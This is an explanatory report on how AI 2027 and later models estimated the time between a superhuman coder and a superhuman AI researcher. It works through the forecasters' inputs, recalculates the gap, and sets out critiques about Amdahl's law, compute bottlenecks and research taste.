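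## April 2025: how AI 2027 estimated the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the gap between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would last 0.3 years (a little under four months). They gave a 15 per cent chance that there would be no gap and a 10 per cent chance that it would last longer than 0.95 years. They based the estimate on how long humans alone would take to get from SC to SAR, and on how much an SC and a SAR would each speed up research.

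It also assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027, as in the story. Lifland told AXRP that he expects an early SC to go with a short gap. If AI masters coding soon, that suggests each step forward takes relatively little extra compute and algorithmic progress, and the steps after coding would probably take little too. Kokotajlo was less sure. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), he suggested that progress after a late SC might be extremely fast, because companies would have so many more chips by then. Both men's median dates for the SC were later than March 2027, so 0.3 years is not their overall forecast of the gap.

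### How long people would need without AI

For human-only time, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the company's researchers get no help from the SC, get no new chips, and do no training run that uses more computation than the SC's own training did. No company has ever been in this position, so they had nothing to measure and divided the question into cases according to what the SC might lack.

| What the SC lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
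|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills it could learn from new training tasks, with no more compute than its coding skills took | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Skills it could learn from new training tasks, but only with much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| Something that needs a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

In the two-year case, the work is mostly engineering. People have to design, build and test tasks that teach research skills, and once the tasks work, the company can afford to train on them.

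Good tasks are not enough if the training needs much more compute. For example, an SC might learn from coding projects that would take a person months, while a SAR might have to practise running large teams of agents on research projects that would take years. The company has no extra chips in this thought experiment, so its researchers would first have to find more efficient algorithms.

In the last case, no set of training tasks would work with the methods that produced the SC. Training might need far too many examples, or depend on reliable scores that research can't supply. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would overcome such a limit in years, not decades. Their precedent was game-playing AI's progress from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero. They said this took about a decade, though it took about six years, from 2015 to 2021.

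AI 2027 also argued that most barriers to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would have blocked a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027 too, so an SC's arrival would be evidence that the barriers are low. This argument is least convincing for the case where a SAR needs a scientific advance. An SC could be built despite the limits described for that case, because code is plentiful and easy to score.

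To simplify the simulation, AI 2027 replaced the three cases that take time with a single lognormal distribution, in which a time below half the median is as likely as one above twice the median. Its median is 4 years and its 80 per cent range is 1.5 to 10 years. Combining the cases directly gives a median just under 4 years and a range of about 1.3 to 12, so the simplification loses little except some of the longest times. Elsewhere, the forecast puts the top of the range at 20 years instead of 10.

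Human-only time should also allow for research getting harder as people use up the easy improvements. The forecasters left this to intuition for the step from SC to SAR, but their numbers for a later step give a rough check. There they assume that the field has done about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the median researcher at the company. Reaching a SAR takes people another five years, which raises the total to 15 years, or by about 0.6 doublings. Over those five years, the AI improves from the level of the median researcher to that of the best, which they treat as roughly a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings. So each doubling of total research doubles the value of the AI's work about four times.

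Davidson's best guess for the same quantity was two doublings in 2022, and he later lowered it to 1.2. His 2022 estimate would roughly double the human-only time, since the figure would be 2.3 if people needed ten more years instead of five. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher number by arguing that Davidson mostly measured how much new algorithms reduce the compute needed for an existing ability. That would undercount abilities that older methods could not reach with any amount of compute. The argument is reasonable, but they had no measurement of how large the undercount is.

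Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo supplied the ideas behind some of the human-only estimates, which Lifland extrapolated to later milestones. Neither had time to estimate every input independently, and the finished forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view.

### The speed-up from a superhuman coder

A superhuman coder (SC) would make coding about 100 times faster. To estimate how much that would speed up research as a whole, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways a company could use almost unlimited coding labour to get more out of the same chips.

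| Effect of the SC | How it works | Change in research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | The company can put all its chips on its most valuable project for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Smaller experiments | Teams redesign their work to need less compute, or move to research that needs little | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Less waste | SCs look for bugs before each run, watch it and stop it once the answer is clear | 1.2 to 2 times |
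| Fancier experiments | Each run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Lack of diversity | The SCs are copies of one another and share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

Flexible priorities account for the largest gain. Suppose a project needs seven days of coding and then five days of experiments on a fifth of the company's chips, twelve days in all. With every chip in the company, the experiments would take one day, but the coding would still take seven. The project would finish in eight days, only 1.5 times as fast, and every other team would have lost its chips. An SC could write the same code in under two hours. The project would then take about five days on a fifth of the chips and about one day on all of them, nearly five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same two figures, 1.5 and 5, to explain why a company with an SC could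 concentrate on its best ideas.

Multiplying the ranges together gives a total of 5.8 times, with a 90 per cent range of 3.4 to 10. The forecasters then considered factors the list left out. SCs might also help to choose experiments, and they could improve the models directly by building better training tasks. But the time people spend thinking and planning might become the limit sooner than expected. The forecasters settled on 5, which they called "just a guess".

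Every range in the table is also a guess, so the width of the total reflects how unsure the forecasters were about each item, not how wrong the list as a whole might be. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes part of the case for these speed-ups as "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities". The rest came from small surveys, which the forecasters used mainly for the SAR.

### The speed-up from a superhuman researcher

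A SAR would do all the research labour, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected that their fictional company could run about 200,000 copies on 5 per cent of its chips. They treated these as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human researchers, each working 30 times faster than a person. They estimated the resulting speed-up in three ways.

AI 2027 began with another list of effects, on top of the superhuman coder's fivefold speed-up. More thinking would improve research taste enough to make research 2 to 8 times faster, and higher-quality taste would make it another 1.5 to 5 times faster. With further gains from smaller, better-designed experiments, and a penalty of up to 70 per cent for shared blind spots, the total speed-up came to 417 times (90 per cent range 130 to 1,900). AI 2027 considered this too high and gave it little weight.

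The next estimate began with an ordinary company and changed it step by step into one staffed by SARs.

| Change to the company | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster with the same chips | 7 | 7 | A poll about compute, with adjustments |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | 52.5 | A survey of eight people |
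| The workers are near-copies with shared blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | About 26 | A guess |

The factor of 7 depends on how much researchers rely on compute. A person who works 30 times faster gets a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. To estimate how much this would slow research, the forecasters asked AI safety researchers in an informal Slack poll how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The median of the six answers was 60 per cent of their current speed, with a range of 20 to 100 per cent. Two of the answers came from one respondent, who answered separately for theory and for experiments.

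Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that researchers at the leading companies depend more on compute than this group does. The safety researchers had also said that ten times more compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer to that question was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end. So the forecasters lowered the 60 per cent to 40, extended it from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, and arrived at 22 per cent:

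30 × 0.22 ≈ 7.

Their formula gives 26 per cent, not 22, and correcting this small error would make the factor nearly 8. The adjustment from 60 to 40 per cent matters more, because without it the formula gives 14. The polls therefore support some loss of speed from scarce compute, but the size of the loss in the forecast is largely the forecasters' own judgment. Lifland would also have raised the 7 to about 10, because AI doesn't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred not to extrapolate that far from the poll.

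The factor of 2.5 comes from the forecasters' survey of eight friends, whose median answer was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. A real company has a mixture, so the forecasters assumed it was already halfway between the two and took the square root, 2.5. Before seeing the answers, they had estimated 4 times, which would have given a factor of 2.

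The remaining estimate came from Forethought's March 2024 interviews about the effect of having 30 fast copies of every employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the typical answer as a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress. They doubled this to get the speed-up in software progress alone, because about half of overall progress comes from larger training runs, which faster research would not speed up. Then they multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 to raise every copy to the level of the best researcher. The result was 24 times, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 112.

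AI 2027 uses 25 as its final figure, mainly because its step-by-step estimate of 26 and its interview-based estimate of 24 were so close. But the two estimates are not independent. Both include the 2.5 from the survey of friends, so an error in that number would shift both in the same direction. Only the step-by-step estimate includes a penalty for shared blind spots. The same penalty would cut the interview-based estimate to about 12.

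The interviews also suggest that multiplying a list of separate effects tends to overestimate the total speed-up. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the interviewees' separate gains from fewer bugs, better priorities, smaller experiments and so on multiply to about 14 times on average, nearly three times their overall answer of 5. The forecasters attribute the difference to great uncertainty and the short time people had to think. The SC's speed-up of 5 is based entirely on such a list. If that list were too high by the same proportion, an SC would only double the speed of research.

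People may also misjudge how much the AI they already use helps them. A footnote to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* cites a METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much AI was speeding up their work. Respondents to the surveys behind the 2025 forecast had to estimate the effect of changes that nobody had experienced, which is harder.

### Combining the inputs

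Dividing 4 years by 5 gives a gap of 0.8 years, and dividing by 25 gives 0.16. The model's gap lies between the two because research speeds up as the AI improves from SC to SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated it with a simulation. The arithmetic below is this report's simplified reconstruction from their published inputs.

According to a footnote in AI 2027, the speed-up grows exponentially between the milestones. If it grows with the share of the work already done, f, the speed-up at any point is 5 × 5^f, which is 5 at the start, about 11 halfway through and 25 at the end.

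| Part of the four human-only years | Speed-up during that part | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 to 7.5 | 60 days |
| Second year | 7.5 to 11 | 40 days |
| Third year | 11 to 17 | 27 days |
| Fourth year | 17 to 25 | 18 days |

The total is 145 days. Adding up infinitely many small steps instead of four parts gives the exact formula:

(4 ÷ 5) × (1 − 1/5) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years.

This median assumes there is a gap. Including the 15 per cent chance of no gap lowers the overall median to about 0.34 years, which agrees with the published 0.3. The 90th percentile is 0.96 years, compared with the published 0.95.

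The forecasters describe the speed-up as rising "over time", which could also mean that it grows with calendar time rather than with the work done. The median would then be about 0.27 years, which also rounds to 0.3, but the 90th percentile would be only 0.78 years. The published figures therefore fit much better if the speed-up grows with the work done.

Lifland told AXRP that dividing human-only time by a speed-up is valid here because both describe research at the same stage. If improvements have become hard to find, they are equally hard to find for people working with or without AI. The human-only time should therefore account for that difficulty, and the speed-up only has to measure how much faster the company does the same research with AI.

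### How much the answer depends on each input

None of the three inputs comes from timing real research with and without AI. The closest things to data are the polls and interviews, which are opinions about hypothetical situations. The following table starts from a gap of 0.40 years and shows how it changes when one input is changed at a time. It uses the same reconstruction and leaves out the 15 per cent chance of zero.

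| Input | Published value | Basis | Slower alternative | Faster alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only time | 4 years | Judgment | 10 years: gap of 1.0 years | 1.5 years: gap of 0.15 years |
| Speed-up from an SC | 5 | A list of guessed effects | 2: gap of 0.73 years | 10: gap of 0.26 years |
| Speed-up from a SAR | 25 | Small surveys and guesses | 12: gap of 0.53 years | 139: gap of 0.23 years |

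The SC's speed-up matters more than the SAR's because the company spends most of the gap in its early stages, when research is slowest. Human-only time matters most, because doubling it doubles the gap and its plausible range is wide. The slower alternatives are not extreme, and if all three were right, the gap would be about 2.3 years.

The published range leaves out uncertainty about the speed-ups, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the things they had no time to model. Their simulation used exactly 5 and 25 every time. The 90th percentile of 0.95 years therefore allows for a long human-only time but not for an SC that speeds up research less than assumed. If human-only time had the longer tail they mention elsewhere, with 20 years at the top of the range, the 90th percentile would rise to about 1.8 years even at the published speed-ups. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch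 gave a median of 0.55 years and a 90th percentile of 2.1 years.

The calculation also applies the same speed-ups to every kind of obstacle. At the published speed-ups, the two-year case in which the company only has to build new training tasks takes about ten weeks, and the five-year cases take about six months. Ten weeks is plausible for work that is largely writing and testing code. The same speed-up seems less plausible if the obstacle is a missing scientific idea, because SCs could test proposals quickly but people would still have to think of them. The AI might also gain little research taste until someone found the answer. Then the speed-up would stay near 5 throughout, and five human-only years would take one year. If coding help only doubled the pace of such work, it would take two and a half years.

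Another omission makes the estimate too long. The company in the calculation gets no new chips, whereas real companies keep adding them. More chips would help most where training a SAR needs more compute than training an SC. The effect would be small over a gap of four months but could be large over two or three years. The model that replaced this method in December 2025 includes growth in compute.

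## 2025: disputes over the length of the gap

A gap of about four months requires fast coding to speed up all of AI research, including the parts that people still do. Several critics doubted this in 2025. Some pointed to the work that a superhuman coder (SC) would leave to people, and others to the chips that experiments need. A few people argued instead that automated coding would allow so many experiments that research taste would matter less.

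### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the gain when only part of a process gets faster. If coding takes up a share f of the research cycle and AI makes it s times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding takes half of the cycle and an SC does it 100 times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the cycle would take as long as before. For the fivefold speed-up in AI 2027, coding would have to take about 81 per cent of the cycle.

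Steve Newman, who expected slower progress than AI 2027 predicted, argued in the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that extreme speed-ups are possible only if almost every detail of the work gets faster. He said that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter at gains as small as 2 times. He also thought that AI 2027 left out much of what AI companies do, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that some of this work would be harder to automate than the rest.

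Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. They imagined an AI that is superhuman at choosing experiments but bad at implementing them. Even if implementation took half of researchers' time and got no faster, they argued, research could more than double in speed because each experiment would be worth more.

That example shows that the time a step takes does not always limit progress. But its AI has taste and cannot code, which is the reverse of an SC. Newman similarly wrote that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire well after learning to implement them. One of the forecasters replied that he did not expect taste to come so much later, and mentioned early signs that AI could learn it. His reply gives a reason to expect a short human-only time, but it does not show that an SC would make research five times faster.

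Newman had also misread one of the milestones. He took "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do, which would leave other work as a bottleneck. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a SAR has to beat people at any work that would otherwise be a bottleneck. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach.

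The objection still applies between SC and SAR, because an SC doesn't have to be good at choosing experiments. Greenblatt accepted this but doubted it would change the forecast much. Starting from a speed-up of 2 instead of 5 lengthens the gap only from about five months to about nine. Newman agreed that his disagreement might really be about human-only time. If that were ten years and the starting speed-up were 2, the gap would be about 1.8 years.

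### What fast coding does to the rest of the cycle

In Amdahl's formula, the other steps take as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect them to get shorter, because a company with almost unlimited coding labour could concentrate its chips on one project, shrink its experiments and waste fewer of them. If coding takes half of the cycle, the other half would have to become about 2.6 times shorter for research to go five times faster.

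Experiments are easier to speed up than thinking. Suppose a research cycle is 50 per cent coding, 30 per cent experiments and 20 per cent planning and discussion. If coding gets 100 times faster and experiments finish five times sooner, the whole cycle gets 3.8 times faster. Even if experiments finished instantly, the cycle would be slightly less than five times faster. To speed it up more, people would have to think faster or let the superhuman coders make some of their decisions.

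Concentrating the chips on one project at a time also helps less than it might seem. Suppose five projects each need a few hours of an SC's coding, then five days of experiments on a fifth of the company's chips. Run side by side, they all finish in a little over five days. If each project in turn gets all the chips, it takes about a day, so the five still take a little over five days. The company runs no more experiments, but it learns the result of its most promising project after about a day and can then change or drop the other four. To benefit, it needs the taste to identify the most promising project and quickly work out what the result means.

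Without the gain from concentrating chips, the effects in Kokotajlo and Lifland's list multiply to about 2.8 instead of 5.8, and the gap grows from about five months to about seven. Their reply to Amdahl's law therefore supports a speed-up above 2, but a speed-up of 5 depends heavily on how well and how quickly people choose.

### FutureSearch's estimate

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median gap of 0.55 years, with a range of 0 to 2.1 years. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, its forecasters assumed an SC in March 2027, which puts their median date for the SAR in October 2027. Their median gap is nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's, and the top of their range is more than twice as high. Their range also includes zero, so they took seriously the chance of no gap.

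In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) of FutureSearch gave practical reasons to expect slower progress in general. They thought AI 2027 might underestimate two problems: real experiments can take weeks, months or years to show researchers what to do next, and researchers and programmers need a great deal of context about their organisation and the outside world. They also expected companies to care more about selling products than about building AI for their own research, and governments to have more time to intervene if development took longer.

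The gap depends most on how long experiments take. If a company needs ten three-week experiments to get from SC to SAR, and must see each result before designing the next, the gap lasts at least 30 weeks, however fast the coding is. Smaller experiments would shorten the gap only if the company could learn the same things from them. The gap could also lengthen if the company moved chips from research to serving customers.

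In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains why FutureSearch expected the SC itself to arrive later. He found it hard to imagine that people could develop an AI for a six-month software task in much less than six months, because they might need that long to produce an example or check the AI's work. Research directions can take even longer to check, so the same argument suggests a long gap.

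Another of his arguments suggests a short gap. A team of coding agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and combine the results. An SC that did this well would already have some of the skills of a research manager, so it would have less left to learn.

FutureSearch disagreed with the other forecasters more about when the SC would arrive than about the length of the gap. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), it predicted that the SC would take about three times as long to arrive as the others predicted. Its median gap was 1.8 times as long as theirs.

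### Can research labour replace computing power?

In his reply to Newman, Greenblatt asked readers to imagine a billion fast copies of each of the best 1,000 mathematicians. He expected them to make pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power, more than 1,000 times faster. He argued that anyone who thinks AI research can't speed up as much has to say what would prevent it, and the most important candidate is compute for experiments.

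Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Below 1, adding labour without adding compute eventually stops helping. A standard formula for research effort is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 0.5, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, and labour is the part that gets faster.

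Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and σ describes how strongly the companies responded:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant.

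If wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use four times as much compute per employee when σ is 2, and the same amount as before when σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu's main version gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. Another version counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow, so a company with ten times as many chips may not be able to run any more of them. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

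The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant. It also makes the second version use training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute. The equation's close fit to the data is therefore weak evidence about σ, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

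Their main result is also uncertain, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moved σ from above 1 to below 1.

The length of the gap depends less on whether σ is above or below 1 than on how far below 1 it is. The table shows the formula's results for a company that starts with compute and labour equally important, then adds labour but no chips.

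| σ | Research effort with 30 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 4.6 times | About 270 times |
| 2.58 | 12 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more chips. If σ is below 1, it could do so indefinitely only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. But getting from SC to SAR takes a limited amount of progress, and labour could still speed that up a great deal if σ is 0.89.

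These estimates also treat all labour as the same, while an SC mainly adds coding. Whitfill and Wu suggest that labour could replace compute because researchers can design and select their experiments more carefully. An SC would leave much of that work to people, so coding labour alone may not easily replace compute even if research labour as a whole can.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson called the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to rapid progress without new hardware, but still thought such progress might well happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson, in work he was about to publish, gave a 50 per cent chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of normal progress into one. That estimate covers the period after AI has both coding and taste, so it is less informative about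 the time before the SAR.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Davidson's note objected that such calculations don't account for which input is scarce now. The commenter imagined a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee. Bob could use the same formula to argue that more labour would barely help, even though most of the company's chips would be idle.

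The formula can account for this if its starting point is right. Suppose σ is 0.5. If 10 per cent more compute would raise a company's research effort by 1 per cent, unlimited labour would multiply that effort by 10. If the same increase in compute would raise effort by 9 per cent, unlimited labour would multiply it by only 1.1. The dispute is therefore also about how short of compute the companies already are.

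Past growth rates don't settle this either. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Greenblatt estimated that each year algorithms were improving 3 to 4 times, hardware was growing 4 times and the effective amount of labour was growing 1.6 times. Labour and hardware grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement in algorithms. If labour caused all of it, each doubling of labour would produce about 2.7 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If labour caused only a quarter, the figure would be about 0.7.

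A comment on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Tamay Besiroglu's observation that software and hardware have improved at very similar rates, both before and during the deep-learning era. This would be expected if hardware drove software progress, but it does not prove that hardware did. Economists still left the question open in late 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the possible compute bottleneck but does not model it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as one of several things that could slow AI self-improvement.

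### The CSET workshop

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a private workshop on automating AI research, with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Newman and Greenblatt both co-wrote the report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Participants broadly agreed that an extremely rapid acceleration was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it, but they disagreed on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

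The report describes four ways automation could proceed. The workshop did not forecast the time between SC and SAR, but each model has implications for it.

| Model | What happens | What it suggests about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI automates more and more research, and faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks | Short |
| Fizzle | AI automates more and more research, but each improvement contributes too little to the next, and capabilities level off early | Long, or the SAR never arrives |
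| Amdahl's law | AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still have to come up with new research programmes | Long |
| Expanding pie | Each time AI takes over some tasks, people find that progress needs new contributions AI can't yet make | The SAR keeps moving further away, even if research is fast |

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of AI progress. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected fast progress thought it would help automate the rest. Those who expected slow progress thought AI was taking the tasks that are easiest to define and check, so its success was weak evidence about the others. Both sides could also explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could blame a lack of general intelligence, and those who expected fast progress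 could blame its software tools.

Better automated coding would not settle the disagreement. If AI wrote all of a company's code but still chose experiments badly, those who expect an intelligence explosion could say that research taste would soon follow, while those who expect bottlenecks, as in Amdahl's law, could say that automation had reached its limit.

Some of the evidence Toner and colleagues want companies to share would be more useful. If a company gave more of its compute to experiments designed by AI, that would suggest it trusted AI's research taste. If it dismissed junior engineers and hired research scientists, it might expect coding, but not taste, to be automated soon. In a fast takeoff, however, AI might sideline researchers before the company changed whom it employed.

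### Replacing taste with many experiments

Some commenters on Newman's post thought AI could make up for poor taste by trying more things. Many fast copies of a moderately able AI could think of far more ideas than people do and test them all. One commenter noted that even blind evolution gets around its limitations by trying something else when one thing fails. The commenter also suggested training very small models very quickly, then using whatever worked in larger ones.

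Suppose 30 per cent of the best scientist's experiments lead to an improvement, but only 10 per cent of a superhuman coder's (SC's) do. To find three improvements, the scientist needs about 10 experiments and the SC about 30. If the SC can run each experiment with a third of the compute, both get the same number of improvements from the same chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses for how much an SC could gain from smaller experiments and less waste multiply to between 1.4 and 4 times, with a middle value of 2.4. Their survey gave a factor of 3.25 for better experiment selection. These numbers suggest that the SC's gains would make up for much, but not all, of the difference in taste.

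Newman accepted that AI can sometimes make up for lower quality with speed and scale, but only if there is a good way to identify the best results. More attempts also produce more false successes. If each useless idea has a 5 per cent chance of looking good in a small test, the SC's 27 failed experiments would produce more than one false success on average, compared with about a third of one for the scientist's 7. Each false success could lead to a much larger experiment that is wasted. Even without this problem, an SC that made up for poor taste by running more experiments would not yet be a SAR, though it would shorten the gap by making research faster.

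Cheap experiments could also help AI develop taste. Another commenter on Newman's post listed three ways for AI to choose better experiments: observe many more of them, learn more from each one, or reason for a very long time with weak taste. The commenter expected returns from the third to diminish quickly. A company might also be able to train AI on interviews with its scientists as well as on its research logs.

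An SC would help most with the first of these, because it could build and run experiments quickly. By 2025, companies were already using AI to produce training tasks. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading company said he had used internal AI tools to create about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself.

Smaller experiments would also give faster feedback. If it takes about 300 experiments to tell good choices from bad ones reliably, running them one after another would take 600 days at two days each, but only 25 days at two hours each.

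Whether this works depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Whitfill and Wu give the example of an experiment that is as informative as a full-sized one but needs only a thousandth of the compute. A company could then run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment. If small models often gave misleading results, an AI trained on those results would learn to choose experiments that don't help with large models.

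Lifland also expected a fairly short gap, because long coding projects are hard to score too. In a comment that Newman quotes in his follow-up post, he pointed out that these projects often lack easily checked intermediate results, so he expected AI to automate coding "not that much before other fuzzier skills".

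## December 2025: a model with research taste as a separate quantity

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, the AI Futures Model, which does not use human-only time, the weakest input to AI 2027's estimate of the gap. The new model represents AI's research taste as a number that rises with effective compute, and the gap ends when AI reaches the level of the best human researcher. This replaces one large guess with several smaller ones, some of which researchers can compare with data.

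### Three stages and one loop

Stage 1 of the forecast lasts until the automated coder (AC) arrives. Stage 2 is the gap between the AC and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Stage 3 begins once human researchers are obsolete and continues through superintelligence to the limits of intelligence.

The same equations apply in every stage. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, talked to the developers for about an hour and then summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The simulation repeats this loop:

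1. People and AI write code, and AI can do a growing share of the coding tasks.
2. The company's coding labour and its compute for experiments determine its experiment throughput.
3. Throughput multiplied by the company's average research taste gives its research effort.
4. Research effort makes the software more efficient, but each further gain takes more effort because people and AI find the easy improvements first.
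5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
6. Higher effective compute makes AI better at both coding and research taste.

Unlike in AI 2027, the company keeps adding chips after AI takes over the coding, but Lifland told AXRP that he expects compute and research staff to grow much more slowly in the 2030s.

### What the milestones now mean

| | April 2025 | December 2025 |
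|---|---|---|
| Coding milestone | Superhuman coder (SC): as productive as the company's coders would be if all were as good as the best, 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous | AC: as productive as the company's present-day coders without AI |
| Research milestone | SAR: matches the best human AI researcher, and is 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous | SAR: gives the company the taste it would have if every researcher were as good as the best, and can also replace its coders |
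| Share of compute | 5 per cent | 5 per cent for coding, 1 per cent for research taste |

The allowance for research taste is smaller because companies now spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding.

Both the coding and research milestones became easier, so the gap between them starts and ends earlier. If an AC arrives in January 2030, an SC in September 2030, a SAR by the new definition in January 2031 and a SAR by the old definition in April 2031, the gap is seven months by the old definitions (SC to old SAR) and twelve by the new ones (AC to new SAR). With other dates, the new gap could be shorter. AI 2027's figure of 0.3 years and any figure from the new model therefore measure different things.

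Lifland told AXRP that people could still be useful for coding after the AC arrives. The company could replace all its human coders, but it might do better by keeping them.

The AI Futures Project made one comparison from the same starting point, running the new model from the SC, not the AC, to superintelligence. The median time was longer than in AI 2027, but the model still gave a 38 per cent chance that this period would be as short as AI 2027's median.

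### How much automated coding speeds up research

The length of Stage 2 depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AC's taste is when it arrives, and how quickly AI's taste improves after that.

The developers estimate experiment throughput with the formula from the dispute over computing power, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well labour can replace compute. They first adjust both inputs for diminishing returns, and the adjustment for labour is large. A company with 100 times as many coders gets about as much done as one whose coders work 10 times faster, because people working in parallel have to divide up tasks and wait for one another. The developers' median estimate implies a σ of 0.87, close to the 0.89 in one of Whitfill and Wu's checks.

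Lifland recalled on AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times faster. Together with σ, this is enough to calculate the effect of smaller improvements in coding:

| How much faster coding gets | How much faster research gets |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 3.5 times |
| Without limit | 15 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in AI 2027 that coding 100 times faster would speed up research 5 times. The new figure of 3.5 is a little closer to the view of critics who invoked Amdahl's law, but it is not well established. According to Kwa's summary, the developers' 90 per cent range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. Coding 100 times faster would speed up research 1.4 times at the low end of that range and almost 9 times at the high end.

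### A scale for research taste

The developers give the median researcher at a leading company a taste of 1. They assume that the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000 researchers, lies 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5, so a researcher s deviations above the median has

taste = 3.7^(s/3.1).

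AI's research taste is measured on the same scale. The AI replaces researchers with worse taste, and the company's taste is the average taste of the AI and the remaining researchers. The last column of the table applies these assumptions to a company whose human researchers' taste follows the usual bell curve.

| AI's position | Human percentile | AI's taste | Company's average taste, compared with people alone |
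|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deviation below the median | 16th | 0.66 | 1.02 times |
| Median | 50th | 1 | 1.12 times |
| 1 deviation above | 84th | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| 2 deviations above | 98th | 2.3 | 2.1 times |
| 3.1 deviations above (SAR) | 99.9th | 3.7 | 3.4 times |
| 9.3 deviations above | None | 51 | 46 times |

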